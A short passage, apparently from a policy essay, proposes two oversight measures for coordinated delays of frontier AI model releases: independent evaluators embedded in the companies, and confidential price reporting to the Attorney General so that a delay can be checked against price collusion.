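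Amodei has proposed, for other reasons, that independent experts work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, and he wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some. These experts could serve as evaluators, confirming that a company was holding back its model without showing a rival anything about it. They would need to be independent of the companies' money and management, because an evaluator who depended on all the members for work would have little reason to report that a delay had become unnecessary.

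The Attorney General could also ask the members to report their prices confidentially before, during and after each delay. Prices for a given level of AI capability tend to fall, so if they suddenly stopped falling during a delay, that would deserve an explanation. The delay might be the cause, since it keeps a better product off the market. If prices stayed up after the delayed models went on sale, the delay would be a much less convincing explanation.
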